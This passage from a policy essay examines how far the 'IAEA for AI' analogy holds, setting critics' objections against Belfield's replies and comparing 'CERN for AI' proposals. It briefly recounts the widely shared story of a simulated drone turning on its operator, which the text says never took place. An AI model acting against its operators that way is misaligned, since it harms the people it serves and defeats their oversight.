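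The last purpose Hatz identifies is to make radical ideas respectable. In the 1940s, serious people proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite that episode when they argue for similarly ambitious controls on AI. Altman's use of the IAEA before the Senate was similar, but he needed an institution that governments had created. The 1940s plans failed, so they show that such a plan can be discussed.

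Hatz presents the finding as an answer to critics who reject the analogy because the technologies differ. It defends researchers well, but the selection rules made this result more likely. The sample included only works that used a nuclear case and made recommendations, so nearly all of them came from people who had found the comparison worth making. The finding is also weak evidence about politicians. Unlike a scholar who borrows the theory of deterrence, a speaker who says "something like the IAEA" does not have to explain which parts apply to AI.

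### Whether the name has been stretched

The Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori described a related problem in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). He used "conceptual stretching" for what happens when people apply a term to more and more cases as if it still meant as much as before, and the term loses meaning. A careful writer who wants to cover more cases instead drops some of the term's defining attributes and switches to a more general term, for example from "nuclear inspectorate" to "inspectorate" and then to "international organization".

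"IAEA for AI" has referred both to an authority that could restrict the deployment of a company's product and to a knowledge-based institution with limited regulatory functions. The phrase's meaning hasn't been stretched, because it was never narrower. The proposals of spring 2023 already differed from one another, as did the academic versions that Nindler and Chesterman had published earlier. The word "IAEA" hasn't lost any meaning either, since everyone still agrees which agency in Vienna it refers to.

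*Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited* (David Collier and James Mahon, 1993) discusses "radial" categories, a later idea that fits better. Members of a radial category each share something with a central example but not necessarily with each other. For instance, a woman who raises a stepchild and a woman who bore a child but didn't raise it are both mothers. Similarly, two versions of an "IAEA for AI" can each resemble the real agency, one in its inspections and the other in its technical assistance, and have little else in common. The phrase still has meaning because it excludes some things, such as a joint research laboratory.

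### Which IAEA the critics reject

Critics began replying to OpenAI's paragraph within weeks, and they too had to decide which of the IAEA's functions they were arguing about. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, focuses on safeguards. Stewart accepts that they give confidence that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but considers the model a poor one for artificial general intelligence. Stewart argues that nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states acted together on nuclear weapons only once they agreed that the threat was real and what it was.

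Yet *International AI Institutions* reports that Stewart also recommends copying the IAEA's advisory missions on protecting nuclear sites. These missions come at the host government's request, and the government decides what to do with the advice. An equivalent for AI could examine how well a laboratory protects its model weights from theft, using the five security levels that the research organization RAND has defined for this purpose. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third level, which should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

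Stewart's argument about consensus is strong against compulsory inspections but much weaker against these missions, because a government can invite advisers without international agreement. The missions are a form of implementation help, the only function that none of the eight proposals coded earlier explicitly assigned to the new agency, so on this function a well-known opponent of the "IAEA for AI" was more specific than its supporters.

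Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also reject safeguards and verification for AI. They call the IAEA "extraordinarily successful" at nuclear safeguards, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, and credit it with helping to reverse several cases of non-compliance. But they argue that this success depends on the material. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is software with countless ordinary uses, and open-source releases make it even harder to contain.

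Afina and Lewis mention that the IAEA promotes nuclear energy but never argue against a promotional agency for AI. They do want an international agency, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or the International Telecommunication Union. For products, they suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments.

They also dislike what the comparison implies about danger. In June 2023 they saw "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential risk, and they thought talk of nuclear war was drawing attention away from people whom AI was already harming. The 2025 AI Frontiers article similarly argues that a nuclear framework "inflates expectations" and distracts from rules for particular sectors. Explaining how inspections would work doesn't answer this complaint, because it would apply equally to an AI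 agency that was modelled on the IAEA but had no inspectors.

Kaushik and Korda begin *Panic about overhyped AI risk* with a widely shared story about an Air Force simulation in which a drone turned on its operator. The simulation never took place, and the official who told the story later called it a thought experiment. They object to a "wholesale ban", so the function they have in mind is prohibition, which is closer to the NPT's role than to the IAEA's.

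CIRSD, a policy center that publishes on international relations, lists Bill Drexel and Michael Depp with Stewart, Kaushik and Korda as nuclear experts on the opposing side. *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI*, Drexel and Depp's 2023 article in *Foreign Policy*, states in its subtitle that AI regulation can't follow "international nuclear controls". Those controls comprise treaties, export rules and inspections, and the IAEA is only one part of them. Drexel and Depp are therefore criticizing something closer to what Belfield would call an "NPT for AI" than to an agency that wrote standards or trained regulators.

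Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, made a narrower objection in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (October 2026). He considered an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because nobody could control the technology's spread. He said calls for a comprehensive ban are politically understandable, but verifying one would be practically impossible. Leading developers may keep their work secret, the technology has a huge number of users, and people can build it into many other systems.

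Kozyulin focuses on the IAEA's verification function, but applies it to a total ban, which few supporters of an "IAEA for AI" have asked for. The number of users matters much more if inspectors have to find every copy of a forbidden program than if they only have to watch the few sites where companies train the largest models. Secrecy is a problem in both cases. Kozyulin, unlike Stewart in 2023, does not question whether the danger is real.

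Hatz's survey of the research literature shows the same mismatch on a larger scale. Supporters cite the IAEA's work on safe use, standards, technical research, safeguards and cooperation. Critics commonly argue that the agency struggles with enforcement, that software is hard to monitor, that AI changes faster than institutions, that private companies dominate it, and that states disagree about the risks. Most of these are much stronger reasons to doubt an inspectorate than to doubt an agency that does technical research or trains regulators.

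### Belfield's replies

Belfield answers three criticisms, and each answer defends a different function. One criticism is that states don't agree on the danger. Belfield replies that the main powers already agree that the most advanced AI could threaten national security. Scientists have not reached a consensus, but government institutes can test new models and produce the missing evidence. This reply defends risk assessment, which is closer to the IPCC's work than to safeguards. Belfield is close to the critics on this point, because Afina and Lewis also want an international body to gather evidence before governments decide on controls.

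However, agreement on the danger may not be enough, because a government that fears a rival's AI might want to build its own faster. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that a multilateral agreement on AI is likely until the major powers reach a similar understanding. Test results could help the powers reach that understanding but can't give them a common interest.

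Belfield's reply to the objection that AI is intangible is the strongest of the three. A trained model is intangible, but training one takes expensive equipment and enormous amounts of electricity, so inspectors could monitor the process much as they monitor uranium enrichment. AI chips also have few suppliers. By Belfield's count, many steps in making advanced ones depend on one to three companies, while each dual-use good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

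This defends monitoring and verification, but only up to the end of training. Afina and Lewis had already granted that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers, but they worried about what happens afterwards, when a product spreads. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, recall that ChatGPT had a million users within days and 100 million within months. Hatz also reports two limits that Sastry and colleagues place on the comparison between chips and uranium: chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Even an inspectorate that did its job perfectly could have no way to contain a dangerous model after a company had published it.

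Belfield attributes the last criticism, that the IAEA itself has been a failure, to Watson's *IAEA AI model has already failed*. Belfield replies that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. That list doesn't include enforcement, so someone who judges the agency by whether states stop violating the rules once caught could accept this reply and still call the agency a failure. Belfield also notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the agency, but a state can join without accepting inspectors.

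Belfield, like Afina and Lewis, formed a favorable view of the agency before Iran shut inspectors out of its bombed facilities in June 2025. The 2023 article listed Iran, "thus far", among the places where the agency had helped to prevent proliferation. That claim about Iran is now harder to defend, but the agency's record on standards and technical assistance is unaffected.

The table separates the questions on which the two sides disagree from those on which they are talking about different bodies.

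| Question | Critics | Belfield | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors contain software once people can copy it? | No, say Afina and Lewis | Accepts that the trained model is intangible | Hardly |
| Can inspectors monitor the largest training runs? | Afina and Lewis say IAEA-style verification won't work | Yes, through chips and data centers | Yes |
| Do states agree enough about the danger? | No, said Stewart in 2023 | Yes on national security, not yet on the science | Partly |
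| Has the IAEA succeeded? | Watson says no; Afina and Lewis said yes | Yes, on standards, promotion and monitoring | Only with Watson, and partly over what counts as success |
| Could anyone verify a total ban on AI? | No, says Kozyulin | Proposes no such ban | They discuss different bodies |
| Should an international body offer advice or gather evidence? | Yes, say Stewart and Afina and Lewis | Yes | No |

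The dispute over training runs is the most important, and it is largely practical. Governments could test whether inspectors can detect a concealed run at a cooperating data center. The inspectors would also need to tell permitted work from restricted work. Hatz cites Hickey, who concluded from a US-Soviet missile treaty that such "distinguishability" is crucial to verification. A trial would not settle whether controlling training is worth the trouble if finished models leak. That depends on how dangerous the leaked models are and how soon others could make their own.

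### The comparison with "CERN for AI"

The IAEA's many functions may not be the main reason that people misunderstand each other about an "IAEA for AI". One way to check is to compare proposals for a "CERN for AI", because CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has one main job. If a name is ambiguous only when the institution has several functions, these proposals should resemble one another.

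A paper from Chatham House, the London think tank, suggests that a CERN-like body could support open research on AI risks and include scientists from countries without much computing power. To study the safety of the most advanced models, the body would need privileged access to them and to their training data. Hassabis has called a "CERN for AI" the "best path for the final few years" of work toward artificial general intelligence, because it would improve safety. Wasil's article in Lawfare likens this to the "Island model" of Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. Under that model, a joint laboratory would research superintelligence inside a highly secure facility. In the version Wasil considers, states would ban such research everywhere else.

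That monopoly has little in common with the real CERN, whose founding convention requires it to publish its results, and governments have never stopped other laboratories from doing particle physics. An open research center and a guarded monopoly both pool money and scientists across borders, but a researcher who supported one could easily oppose the other.

Some "CERN for AI" proposals aren't modeled on CERN. After European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for a CERN for AI, Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* offered a blueprint based on "an ARPA-type model". ARPA was the American defense agency that paid outside teams to attempt risky research, whereas CERN is a laboratory built around shared machines. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* objects to the Commission's own use of the label, noting that twelve countries founded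 CERN with a binding treaty to build what none of them could build alone. This objection is close to Sartori's complaint about conceptual stretching. "CERN for AI" is a better example of such stretching than "IAEA for AI", because some of its users have kept the name but dropped the features that made CERN distinctive.

A reply in the discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that the Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, found 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects with the label "CERN for AI". They were of four kinds: a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint project to build the most advanced models. This rough count is secondhand, and the reply was, according to its writer, produced with the AI model Claude, but the other sources support the general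 picture. The rest of the post's title recommends an IAEA instead, as if that name were clearer.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has argued for a "CERN for AI" but has doubts about the phrase. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* lists choices that it leaves open, such as whether the project would replace other AI development or exist alongside it, and how to sell the results. These choices could lead to very different outcomes, and Brundage was unsure whether to keep using the term, though the main alternative, "Manhattan Project for AI", seemed no clearer.

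So the problem is largely common to proposals named after precedents, but the IAEA's history makes it worse because people who disagree about an "IAEA for AI" can each correctly point to something the agency does. If someone describes a "CERN for AI" as a secret monopoly, others can correct them by pointing to CERN itself.

Critics of the nuclear comparison have the same problem with the precedents they prefer. Afina and Lewis want an AI agency inspired by the IPCC that would assist negotiations and carry out long-term research. The real IPCC assesses existing research, and *International AI Institutions* quotes its motto of being "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". A government that agreed to an "IPCC for AI" because of the name might expect a panel that writes reports and might not expect it to help negotiate a treaty.
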